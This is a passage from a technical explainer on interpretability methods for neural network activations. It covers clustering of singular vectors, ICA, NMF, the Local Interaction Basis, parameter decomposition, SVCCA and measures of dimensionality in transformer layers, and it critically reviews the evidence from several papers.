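where n and m are the numbers of images in the clusters and D is the distance between their centres. With 50 images in each, the height is about 7.1D, so a threshold of 15 keeps them apart if D is more than about 2.1. With 95 images in one and 5 in the other, the height is about 3.1D, and D must be more than about 4.9. A minority concept therefore has to be more than twice as far away to count as a separate cluster.

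The merge height also grows with the number of images. If we take the top 1,000 images instead of 100 and find the same two equal groups, it more than triples. Thresholds are therefore comparable only between directions analysed in the same layer, with the same number of images and the same activation scaling.

### Do singular vectors need less splitting than neurons?

Graziani and colleagues ran the hierarchical clustering on every singular vector in Mixed_7b and on the individual neurons. Most singular vectors yielded a single cluster, while a large number of neurons yielded two or more. They conclude that the decomposition is necessary and makes directions with one meaning easier to find. This is their main evidence that singular vectors are better units than neurons, but a direction can yield a single cluster for other reasons.

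Suppose a direction's 100 images have nothing in common, and the activation vectors of every pair are 12 apart. As clusters of these images grow, their centres move closer together, which exactly offsets the growing factor in Ward's formula. Every merge then happens at a height of 12, so a threshold of 15 puts all 100 images into one cluster. The procedure would count this direction as having a single meaning, even though it has no identifiable meaning.

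This matters because the count covers all 2,048 singular vectors, most of which have far less variance than the leading ones. The images with the highest coefficients on a low-variance axis may share little else. A simple control would be to run the clustering on random sets of images. If these also tend to form one cluster, the count is weak evidence that the singular vectors are meaningful.

The comparison also favours singular vectors because it counts clusters at only one end of each vector. A neuron after a ReLU has one informative end because its lowest value is zero, but a singular vector has two, and its sign is arbitrary. Counting the clusters at both ends of a singular vector would be fairer.

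Both counts miss concepts that are rare among the top images. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) describes a neuron in the language model GPT-2 small for which texts showing the main behaviour outnumber those showing a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1. A set of 100 examples would contain about two of the second type, and the five-image minimum would remove them. For each neuron, Foote kept the first 100 texts he found that activated it to at least 75 percent of its maximum, instead of the strongest 100. This captures more of what a neuron does below its peak.

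In tests on labelled images, however, principal components detected concepts less precisely than neurons. Doumanoglou and colleagues treated directions in the last convolutional layer of five image classifiers as concept detectors. They gave each detector the label it matched best, then measured its precision, the share of the image patches it marked that had that label. Average precision ranged from 0.15 to 0.29 for principal components and from 0.47 to 0.69 for neurons. For Inception v3, the figures were 0.26 and 0.58.

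Unlike the cluster count, this test uses individual patches instead of whole images, and it penalises a direction whose concept is missing from the labels. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore added a measure that doesn't need labels. It uses another neural network to measure how much the image regions that most activate a detector differ from each other. Neurons also did better on this measure in all five classifiers, although the difference in Inception v3 was tiny (7.35 against 7.38, where lower is better).

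Newer results for an image transformer are mixed. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) compared methods for choosing directions in DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, keeping only the leading quarter of the principal components. Three vision-language models compared the top images for pairs of directions from different methods and chose the more coherent set. Principal components won 54 percent of their comparisons, and neurons won 43 percent of theirs. A component's activity on new images was also easier to predict from a single concept than a neuron's. But a component's top images were less similar to each other than a neuron's, measured by DINOv2's own activation vectors. Both similarity and predictability fell when Bağcı and colleagues kept more components.

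These results give little reason to think that a typical singular vector has a clearer meaning than a typical neuron. The leading singular vectors may be clearer in some networks. The cluster counts don't settle this, because they can't distinguish a coherent set of images from an incoherent one.

### What people saw in the concepts

Graziani and colleagues tested the coherence of their concepts with 30 participants. Each of ten questions had four images for one concept vector and one image for another, showing only the parts of each image where its concept was active. Participants identified the odd one out 88 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

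Participants also named each concept after seeing three masked images for it, and Graziani and colleagues judged all their labels accurate. When participants saw other people's labels, more than 91 percent agreed on every question. Agreement was lowest for dog breeds, where people disagreed about which animal the masked images showed.

The intruder test is good evidence that the ten concepts were coherent. The agreement figures are weaker evidence, because people may accept any plausible label. The study also didn't compare these concepts with neurons or unsplit singular vectors, so it can't show that either the decomposition or the clustering improved anything.

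An earlier, smaller study by O'Mahony and colleagues tested the splitting more directly. It took concepts from the first eight neurons in the layer, and the intruder in each question came from another concept vector with the same starting point. Eight participants, three of them experts, answered all four intruder questions correctly. This suggests that people can tell apart the groups that the clustering separates, at least for a few neurons.

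### Why centroids resemble every image

In tests by O'Mahony and colleagues, the images in a cluster matched their concept vector much better than the original neuron axis. The concept vector is an average of the same images' activations, but that probably explains only part of the gap. A larger part probably comes from the mean activation. After a ReLU, activation vectors have no negative components, so they resemble each other and any average of them.

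The four photographs from the earlier sections have activation vectors (12, 6), (6, 0), (10, 2) and (8, 4). Their mean, (9, 3), represents no particular concept, yet each photograph has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with it and at most 0.45 with the axis of the second neuron. The relative difference can be much larger in layers with more neurons. If each of 2,048 channels varies independently with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the average of many randomly chosen images has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with a new image, compared with about 0.016 for a typical neuron axis. A centroid can therefore score much higher than a neuron on this measure without representing anything specific.

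A better baseline is the centroid of randomly chosen images, or of another cluster. Subtracting the dataset's mean activation from each centroid also helps, because it leaves the direction in which the cluster differs from the average image. For example, the activations for the third and fourth photographs have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, but subtracting the mean turns them into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which point in opposite directions.

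An experiment by Bağcı and colleagues shows how centroids can benefit from the choice of measure. They used centroids of activation vectors as directions and scored how similar each direction's top images were in the same activation space. The centroids scored higher than the researchers' own method, as the researchers expected given how the directions were constructed. But the centroids did worse when vision-language models judged the images, and much worse when the test was to predict a direction's activity from a single concept.

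### Rotating towards independence or sparsity

Instead of splitting each singular vector after finding it, an analyst can choose different axes from the start. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the activations vary independently, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. It usually begins with the principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

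z = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(φ − μ),

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of variances. This step, called whitening, gives every coordinate a variance of 1. If we now rotate z by any rotation matrix R, the coordinates of Rz are still uncorrelated and still have a variance of 1. Covariance therefore can't tell us which rotation is best, so ICA uses other properties of the distribution.

One common choice is kurtosis, which is high when a quantity is usually near its typical value but occasionally far from it. Suppose a concept is present at full strength in 10 percent of images and absent from the rest. The excess kurtosis of its strength, measured relative to a normal distribution, is about 5.1. For an equal mixture of two such independent concepts, it is only about 2.6. Rotating the axes to maximize kurtosis therefore separates the two. In the earlier example with directions 60 degrees apart, ICA could recover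 both van graphics and dog fur, provided their strengths were not normally distributed.

ICA can find concept directions that aren't orthogonal in the original latent space, but it can't find more concepts than the layer has dimensions, so it doesn't solve superposition. Its central assumption, that concepts occur independently, is doubtful for photographs, where tyres often appear with roads and a dog can't also be a cat. Whitening amplifies directions with very little variance, so analysts usually discard those directions first and may lose an important one.

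Varimax, a method from factor analysis, rotates the first k principal axes within the subspace they span to find axes that each depend on only a few neurons. For axes of length one, it maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all their components. An axis that lies along one neuron contributes 1 to this sum, while an axis spread evenly over 2,048 neurons contributes 1/2,048. The rotated axes remain orthogonal, but the images' coordinates on them are generally correlated.

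Applying varimax to all the axes of a layer would return the neurons, since no other orthogonal basis scores as high. If we apply it to only the k highest-variance axes, it can search for groups of a few neurons within the subspace they span, which makes sense if many features each combine a few neurons. This search makes little sense in a transformer's residual stream, where depending on few coordinates has no special meaning.

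### Building activations from parts that only add

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) doesn't rotate axes at all. It approximates the activation matrix as

Φ ≈ AB,

where the k columns of A are directions, B holds the amount of each direction in each input, and no entry in either matrix is negative. A typical algorithm fixes A and finds the best B, then fixes B and finds the best A, and repeats until the squared error stops falling. Because no direction can cancel part of another, the directions tend to act like parts, such as wheels and windows, that add up to the whole.

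NMF's directions can overlap, so it can separate some mixtures that PCA can't. But its results can depend on the starting values, and the data can't be centred because that would produce negative numbers. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that NMF can't represent a concept that lowers some activations. It is unsuitable for EfficientNet, one of their five classifiers, because that network's activation function allows negative values. When k equals the number of neurons, NMF can reproduce the activations perfectly by returning the neurons themselves.

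In the precision tests, NMF usually scored close to the neurons. With 1,792 directions in Inception v3, for example, NMF scored 0.60 and the neurons scored 0.58.

A variant called semi-NMF allows negative components in the directions but not in the amounts. Bağcı and colleagues used it on DINOv2 with eight times as many directions as neurons, and their vision-language judges preferred its results to those of every other method, including their own. However, it captured only 57 percent of the variance in the activations, and replacing the activations with its reconstructions reduced classification accuracy from 84.3 to 78.3 percent. The directions were also only moderately stable, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 between matched directions from runs with different starting values.

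### Learning separate directions for reading and writing

Measuring a concept and changing it can need different directions because concepts overlap. In the 60-degree example, the network represents van graphics along (1, 0), but a projection onto (1, 0) also rises when a picture contains dog fur. To measure van graphics alone, we need a direction perpendicular to dog fur, such as (1, −0.58). Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both directions for every concept, without using labels:

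1. Train a set of linear detectors on the activation vectors of image patches, with penalties that push each patch to activate only a few detectors and prevent any detector from marking almost everything or almost nothing.
2. For each detector, estimate the direction in which activations change as its measurement rises, using only patches where the detector finds the concept.
3. Penalise any overlap between one concept's measuring direction and another concept's representing direction.
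4. Move each patch to a point where every detector is undecided, and train the directions so that the classifier is also as uncertain as possible there. This encourages the detectors to find concepts that the classifier uses.

The restriction in step 2 handles concepts that exclude each other. If a patch can show a car or a tree but not both, an estimate over all patches would mix the car direction with the opposite of the tree direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues assume that, within car patches, the strengths of the two concepts vary independently.

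They tested this on artificial data with three concepts in eight dimensions. The true directions overlapped and had both positive and negative components, and the method recovered all three. Without the penalty in step 3, it still detected the concepts, but the typical error in their measured strengths rose from 0.06 to 0.31. PCA and NMF can't produce directions like these, and k-means centroids would point towards the average activation. They did not consider ICA, which allows overlapping directions but assumes that the concepts occur independently. These data violate that assumption because each patch contained exactly one of the three concepts.

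In real classifiers the method generally did well. The figures below are for Inception v3, with 2,048 neurons and 1,792 directions for each of the other methods:

| | Precision | Detectors active per patch | Difference among top image regions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.58 | 10.3 | 7.35 |
| Principal components | 0.28 | 33.3 | 7.39 |
| NMF | 0.60 | 7.7 | 7.29 |
| Learned pairs | 0.89 | 2.2 | 6.92 |

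Few detectors are active partly because the training directly rewards this. Precision also depended on the number of pairs, falling to 0.75 with 2,048, and the method had no clear advantage over NMF in the VGG16 classifier. Still, the improvement in Inception v3 is large, and it also appears on the measure that doesn't use labels.

In four of the five classifiers, moving activations along principal components changed the predictions at least slightly more than moving them along the learned directions, even though the learned directions were easier to interpret. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that less interpretable directions may represent complex interactions between concepts. If so, an analyst who keeps only directions that people can name may leave out some of what affects the predictions.

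### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

The remaining approach looks at why a neuron became active. A neuron that responds to both vans and dogs probably receives the two signals from different neurons in the previous layer. If q is the previous layer's activation vector and w is the neuron's incoming weights, each earlier neuron j contributes wⱼqⱼ. Foote clustered these contributions for neurons in GPT-2 small and found tighter, better separated groups than when he clustered the input vectors alone. The average distance within clusters fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between them rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The two sets of distances are measured in different spaces, so the comparison is only approximate.

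Bağcı and colleagues use the same contributions to divide a neuron into smaller units without changing the network's output:

1. Collect the image patches that activate the neuron most strongly and calculate the contributions for each one, scaled to length one.
2. Group the patches with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters, chooses their number from the data and leaves ambiguous patches out.
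3. Create a subunit for each cluster. Give each incoming weight to the subunits whose clusters clearly depend on it most, or divide it equally among all the subunits if none clearly stand out.
4. Add the subunits' values together before applying the neuron's nonlinear function.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 for van graphics, 3 for dog fur and 1 for edges, which contribute to both concepts. Splitting the neuron gives one subunit the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the other (0, 3, 0.5). The subunits' weights always add up to the original neuron's, so every prediction stays the same.

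On DINOv2, the top images for each subunit had an average similarity of 65 percent, compared with 36 percent for whole neurons. Dividing the weights at random worked much worse, so the gain doesn't come just from having more units. The advantage over clustering activations is that each subunit has its own weights, so an analyst can turn off the dog-fur part of a neuron and see what changes. Removing a centroid direction affects every concept that overlaps with it.

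The method treats each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept. It currently works only for layers in which each neuron computes a simple weighted sum of its inputs. It also starts from neurons instead of a variance-aligned basis, but the same idea could apply to a singular vector u computed before the nonlinear function. If W is the matrix of incoming weights, the projection onto u is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations with weights Wᵀu, so an analyst could divide those weights as the method divides a neuron's. For axes computed after a ReLU, like those in a convolutional layer, the projection is not such a weighted sum, so the division would not be exact.

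## Aligning the basis with the next layer as well as the data

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) uses the next layer to choose the axes themselves, whereas ranking principal components by output sensitivity keeps the same axes. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed it in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). They wanted each direction to affect the next layer and to interact with only a few of its features.

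The theory comes from a companion paper by many of the same researchers, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). It argues that networks are hard to interpret partly because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose neuron B's activation is always half of neuron A's. A next-layer neuron with weights of 1 on A and 2 on B then gives the same result as one with weights of 2 on A and 0 on B, so the first has two interactions where one is enough. Directions that the later layers ignore also allow different weights to compute the same function. LIB removes both kinds of redundancy, in the hope that what remains will be easier to interpret.

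### How the basis is computed

For one layer, the calculation has five steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation μ and rotate the activations to their principal components.
2. Drop the components with practically no variance and divide each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation. This is the same whitening step that begins independent component analysis, and it gives the whitened coordinates z.
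3. For every input, compute the gradient of each next-layer feature with respect to z. Stack all these gradients as the rows of one tall matrix J. With N inputs and m next-layer features, J has N × m rows.
4. Apply singular value decomposition to J without centring it. Its right singular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are the new axes. They are also the eigenvectors of M = JᵀJ/N.
5. Drop the axes with eigenvalues near zero, because moving along them hardly changes the next layer. Multiply the position on each remaining axis by the square root of its eigenvalue, which measures its influence.

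Step 3 uses the next-layer features that LIB has already found, so the procedure starts at the output and works backwards. In the final layer, Bushnaq and colleagues only centre the activations and rotate them to principal components. Step 5 shrinks features with little influence, which makes their gradients small in the layer before, so a direction that feeds only such features also gets a low score.

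In a transformer, a feature at one token can affect features at many later tokens, so the exact calculation needs a gradient for every pair of positions. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid most of this work by multiplying the next-layer feature at each position by a random sign, +1 or −1, and taking the gradient of the sum. When this gradient is squared, the products of gradients from different positions cancel on average, leaving the squares needed to compute M.

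The four photographs from earlier sections illustrate the steps. Their activations have variances of 9 along the sum axis and 1 along the difference axis. Suppose the next layer's only feature copies neuron A. After whitening, the feature's gradient is (2.12, 0.71), so the new axis lies between the two principal components. After the rescaling in step 5, the position on this axis is A − 9, which is neuron A with its mean subtracted. The other axis measures B − 0.8A, the part of neuron B that A doesn't predict. Nothing in the next layer depends on it, so LIB drops it.

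The two features in this example are uncorrelated, but the directions used to read them are not orthogonal in the original latent space. LIB therefore lacks the orthogonality of a variance-aligned basis.

### What happens to the order of variance

After whitening, the axes are no longer ordered by variance. In the four photographs, both axes have the same variance after step 2, so the sum axis no longer stands out. Whitening comes before the second rotation because whitened coordinates stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so the second rotation can align the axes with the gradients without reintroducing correlations.

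Variance still influences the result because it affects the gradients. One unit along a whitened axis is one standard deviation of the original activations, √λ, so the gradient along that axis is the original slope times √λ. A low-variance direction can therefore rank first if the next layer amplifies it enough, while a high-variance direction that has no effect on the next layer ranks last. For a single linear output, this product of slope and standard deviation is the root-mean-square contribution used earlier to rank fixed axes.

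The order also no longer depends on the scale of the neurons. Tripling neuron B's activations and dividing its outgoing weights by three rotated the leading principal component, but it doesn't change the LIB features. In the companion paper, Bushnaq and colleagues prove that an invertible linear change of coordinates can change only the sign of the features, provided that the next layer's weights compensate and no two eigenvalues of M are equal.

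If the step to the next layer is linear, the method also achieves the sparsest interactions possible, because each feature connects to exactly one feature in the next layer. A nonlinear layer has different gradients for different inputs, so the best axes for one input may not suit another. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition of all the stacked gradients as a guess at the best basis for the whole dataset, and they have not proved that it gives the sparsest interactions.

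### Small networks that add numbers

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with plain principal components by drawing each network as a graph, with features as nodes and an edge between each pair of features in adjacent layers. They measured the strength of each edge with integrated gradients. To see how many edges a network needs, they removed edges from weakest to strongest until accuracy dropped below a set level. Removing an edge means calculating the later feature as if the earlier one were zero, while all other features in the later layer still receive the earlier feature's real value.

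The researchers first trained five small transformers, from different random starting weights, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Earlier work had found that transformers solve this task by representing the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combining the waves to find the answer, so an analyst knows roughly what a good feature should look like.

Bushnaq and colleagues searched the first 25 middle-layer features of each model for irrelevant ones, meaning features with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. Across the five models, they counted about 14 among the principal components (their list has 15) and 3 in the new basis. They call the count a rough measure. All of the irrelevant features were in the lower half of the 25, so an analyst who studied only the leading principal components would have seen none of them.

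The contrast was stronger in the last layer, where many principal components had no effect on the output. The problem is easier to solve there because the next step is a fixed linear projection, which an analyst can apply before computing the principal components.

LIB was no better than principal components at isolating single frequencies. Bushnaq and colleagues took the top ten features in each layer and counted those with more than 90 percent of their variance at one frequency. Over the five models, the totals were 74 for LIB and 68 for principal components, but without one model, where the counts were 13 and 5, they were 61 and 63. The results for sparsity were mixed. LIB needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP layer in only three.

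### One direction for animals and vehicles

LIB's clearest success was on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The five networks each had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified about 47 percent of the test images correctly. In every layer of every network, LIB needed fewer edges than principal components to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In one network, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, though two 60-neuron layers have 3,600 possible edges between them.

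The strongest edges formed a path through the network, and the features along it all helped to distinguish animals from vehicles. Bushnaq and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well a single direction makes this distinction. The AUROC is the probability that the direction ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The direction in the final layer scored 0.932, close to the 0.946 of the network's own output. Principal components spread the distinction over several directions.

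The labels "animal" and "vehicle" explained only 54 percent of the variance along this direction, so the direction might have had a second function. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues corrected the activations by moving each image to the average position of its true group. Accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent.

Some gain in accuracy was likely, because the correction supplies information about the right answer. But the correction also deletes everything else the direction carries, which should have reduced accuracy if much of it was useful, so the test supports the interpretation. Applying the same correction to the best principal component would show how much of the gain comes from having the distinction on one axis.

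### Little improvement in language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to GPT-2 small. With either basis, they could remove 80 to 95 percent of the edges before the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) rose by 0.1. LIB had a slight advantage in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the results were noisy. They chose the limit of 0.1 arbitrarily and don't claim that a model with this much extra error works as well as before.

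The directions were no easier to interpret than principal components. The first four depended almost entirely on a token's position in the text, as principal components also did. Most of the others had no clear meaning. The texts that activated one direction most strongly were mostly about a graphics card with "Hawk" in its name or contained surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained the texts that activated it moderately. Another direction responded most strongly to the first tokens of surnames and brand names, with many exceptions. The connections across attention and MLP layers remained dense, and the researchers found no separate modules.

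### Why the method may have failed

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition. LIB can't return more axes than the layer has neurons. The researchers knew about superposition but chose to test the simpler assumption that features don't outnumber dimensions, because most other researchers were already assuming superposition.

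For example, the method cannot recover three features that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If their strengths vary independently and equally, the variance is the same in every direction. If the next layer has one ReLU neuron reading each feature, the average squared gradient is also the same in every direction. All the eigenvalues of M are then equal, so the method cannot single out a pair of axes, and no pair could match three features anyway. More data would not help, because M contains only averages of products, which don't show that the features are usually active one at a time.

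Averaging over all inputs can fail even without superposition. Suppose the next layer depends on one direction in half of the texts and on another, 60 degrees away, in the rest. If it is equally sensitive to both, the leading singular vector of the stacked gradients lies halfway between them, just as the leading principal component lay halfway between the directions for van graphics and dog fur.

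LIB also averages variances and gradients separately. A direction might vary widely in computer code, where it has no effect on the next layer, and hardly at all in ordinary prose, where the next layer is sensitive to it. Both averages would be large, so LIB would rank the direction highly even though it seldom affects anything. In the theoretical paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call the independence of activations and gradients a strong assumption. They suggest that dropping it may be possible only with more directions than dimensions, which would bring the theory back to superposition.

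Commenters discussed another explanation on Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis*, a post summarizing both papers on the forum LessWrong. Attention uses the softmax function to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is very close to 1, a small change in the scores has almost no effect, so the gradient may miss a connection that matters. Someone replied that they doubted this, because averaging gradients along a path from a baseline had given similar results.

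A shortage of data could explain some of the failure. The researchers computed GPT-2 small's principal components from 51 million tokens but its gradients from only 512,000, because even that many took about 24 hours of GPU time. TinyStories-1M is a much smaller model trained on simple stories, and its residual stream is one-twelfth as wide. For its gradients they used about 10 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many, and LIB was consistently sparser than principal components across attention and MLP layers.

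But Apollo Research report in their summary that the extra data didn't produce interpretable features in TinyStories-1M either. Bushnaq and colleagues decided against a larger run on GPT-2 small because they thought even removing 90 percent of the edges instead of 80 would not make the model understandable. So more data might have improved the sparsity results, while the lack of interpretable directions probably has another cause. Superposition is the best candidate, but the experiments didn't separate its effects from those of averaging.

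### Subspaces instead of single axes

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) drops the earlier method's requirement that each unit be a single axis. It divides the latent space into subspaces of several dimensions, chosen so that activation vectors have close neighbours within each one. This suits the three-feature example, where the plane is meaningful but no pair of axes in it is.

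The paper reports that the subspaces are usually interpretable and consistent, but that the division is still too coarse. The method uses only the distribution of the activations. Unlike LIB, it does not account for the next layer, so an analyst would have to test separately whether the model uses a given subspace.

### From activations to weights

The researchers behind LIB instead began to decompose the weights. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* explains why. Decomposing a layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features that explain the statistics of those activations, and these may differ from the features the model uses in its computations. LIB's use of gradients partly addressed this problem, but its units were still directions in activation space.

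In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write all of a network's parameters as a sum of components. Training pushes the components to add up to the original parameters and to be as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Different inputs can use different components, so the method doesn't have to find one set of axes that suits the average input. It worked on toy models but needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

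Two other methods appeared within months. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) also uses gradients, but reconstructs each input's gradient from a few directions in parameter space. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) revised the earlier method so that it needs less compute, is more robust, and recovers the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this version to transformers, including GPT-2 small.

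In May 2026, the approach reached a complete language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is a small remainder. Each piece reads the activation vector's position along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. An ordinary singular value decomposition of W has the same form, but its directions are orthogonal, so it can't have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. The new method allows more, which lets it handle superposition.

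A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1, and training keeps these estimates as low as possible. To prevent the network from giving every piece a low estimate, the method partly or wholly removes pieces with low estimates and penalises any change in the output. The 2025 version removed random combinations. The 2026 version searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, which makes it harder for a necessary piece to keep a low estimate.

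Bushnaq and colleagues compared the pieces with the features of transcoders, small networks trained to imitate a layer using only a few active features at a time. The pieces were about as interpretable as the transcoder features and reproduced the model's behaviour better for a given number of active parts. They also separated computations spread over several attention heads. The researchers used the pieces to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emoticons.

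The developers made these comparisons themselves on one small model, but the results are much better than LIB's on GPT-2 small. They don't establish why LIB failed there, because the new method differs from LIB in several ways. It allows more pieces than dimensions, measures the importance of each piece separately at each token, tests pieces by removing them instead of relying on gradients, and decomposes weights instead of activations.

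## What these bases show about how layers are organised

A basis computed from a layer's activations provides directions to interpret and also describes the layer as a whole. It shows how many directions the activations vary along, which differences between inputs account for most of the variance, and which inputs have activations far from the rest.

### Comparing layers with SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, asked whether a trained layer needs as many directions as it has neurons. They describe each neuron by its activations over the whole dataset, which is one row of the activation matrix, and each layer by the subspace that its neurons span. Two layers can then be compared even if they have different numbers of neurons, as long as both receive the same inputs:

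1. Apply singular value decomposition to each layer's activations and keep enough directions to account for most of the variance, such as 99 percent.
2. Find the combination of the first layer's directions and the combination of the second layer's directions whose values are most strongly correlated over the inputs. This is canonical correlation analysis.
3. Find further pairs in the same way, requiring each new combination to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer.
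4. Average the correlations to get one similarity score.

The first step drops the weakest directions because the correlations ignore variance, so a direction with almost no variance would count as much as the leading one. Dropping them also reduces the risk of false matches when there are too few inputs. If each layer has 500 neurons and we use only 500 inputs, the second step has enough adjustable weights to produce perfect correlations even when the layers have nothing in common.

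The correlation step is unaffected by affine transformations, which include rotating the axes and rescaling individual neurons. Raghu and colleagues describe the whole comparison this way, but rescaling a neuron changes the variances used in the first step to choose which directions to keep.

The SVCCA paper (Raghu et al., 2017) found that trained networks performed equally well with far fewer directions than neurons, so a layer's width is a poor guide to how many directions the network needs. It also compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that those nearest the input settled first. It therefore proposed training schedules that save computation and reduce overfitting.

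### Different ways to count dimensions

Researchers have since measured the dimensionality of language models in several ways, which can give very different answers for the same activations. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and the variance along its nth principal component is proportional to 1/n. This is a power law, meaning that the variance falls steadily without any sharp drop that would separate the directions in use from the rest. The common measures then give the following results:

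| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the variance in the first 30 components | 45 percent |
| Components needed for 90 percent of the variance | about 1,680 |
| Stable rank: total variance divided by the largest variance | 8.9 |
| Effective rank | about 3,140 |

To calculate the effective rank, we divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is

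exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − … − p_d log p_d).

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is k. The result is high in the example because singular values are square roots of variances, which gives weak directions more weight. The same formula applied to the variances would give only about 430.

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 principal components accounted for 40 to 90 percent of the variability in the residual streams of language models with roughly 5,000 dimensions. The paper takes this as a sign that the models can be mapped onto a low-dimensional subspace, but that doesn't follow at the lower end of the range. In the power-law example, the first 30 components have 45 percent of the variance, but the other 4,066 have more than half.

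The choice of data may also have raised the figure. The researchers combined activations from all layers, so differences between layers could contribute to the leading components. The texts were prompts that teach a task through examples, and these prompts probably vary less than ordinary writing. However, scaling every activation vector to length one prevented a few very long vectors from dominating the result.

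*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses stable rank to study attention in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each token, an attention head computes a query and a key, which determine how much tokens draw on each other, and a value, which is the information they pass on. All three had low stable ranks in every layer, with those of queries and keys generally slightly lower than those of values. This is useful for compression, the paper's purpose. But stable rank depends only on the ratio of the total variance to the largest variance, so a low stable rank doesn't show that the other directions are negligible.

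A variance threshold gives a less extreme result. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) found that most attention heads in the final layer of a pretrained language model needed fewer than half of their value dimensions to reach 90 percent of the total variance. The number of dimensions needed for any input can't exceed its number of tokens, so short texts would lower the count regardless of how the model works.

### Attention outputs fill fewer directions

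The attention and MLP blocks of a transformer both add their outputs to the residual stream, but the attention outputs use fewer of its dimensions. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million activation vectors each for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where each vector has 4,096 dimensions. After centring, the effective rank was about 60 percent of the full dimension for the attention outputs and about 90 percent for both the MLP outputs and the residual stream.

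This difference is much too large to come from sampling. When Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation on five separate samples, the effective rank of the attention outputs averaged 2,523, with a standard deviation of only 0.4.

They also tested how many directions the model needs by replacing the activations with zeros, measuring how much the prediction error rose, and then restoring the singular directions in order of variance. Recovering 99 percent of the lost performance took 39.1 percent of the dimensions for the attention output, 95.3 percent for the MLP output and 96.9 percent for the residual stream. Comparing attention with the MLP is fairer than comparing either with the residual stream, because each is a single block's contribution. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers have added, so the unrecovered 1 percent probably represents a larger error there.

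The effective ranks vary more between models than the headline figures suggest. The table gives them as percentages of each model's dimensions, calculated from the middle-layer results that Wang and colleagues report:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English text | 67 | 92 | 85 |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English text | 57 | 77 | 86 |
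| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English text | 65 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 44 | 58 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 58 | 87 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 59 | 85 | 49 |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, but in two of the Qwen3 rows the residual stream's is lower still. A likely reason is that a few directions in the residual stream have very large variance, as Delisle and Tan found in an earlier Qwen model. Wang and colleagues excluded activation vectors whose lengths were more than five standard deviations from the mean, but very long vectors can pass this filter if they are common enough to inflate the standard deviation.

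The low rank of attention outputs comes partly from the model's weights. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads into one vector z, then multiplies it by a matrix W to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. For any direction e of length one, let v = Wᵀe. The variance of the attention output along e is then

‖v‖² × (the variance of z along v/‖v‖).

Wang and colleagues calculated two factors for each singular direction, one that depends only on the weights and another that depends on how the heads' outputs, z, vary. The spectrum mostly followed the variance of z in the leading directions, but its decline in the weakest ones came mainly from the weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads write to overlapping subspaces. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads with 128 dimensions each, so they could fill all 4,096 dimensions of the output only if their subspaces didn't overlap.

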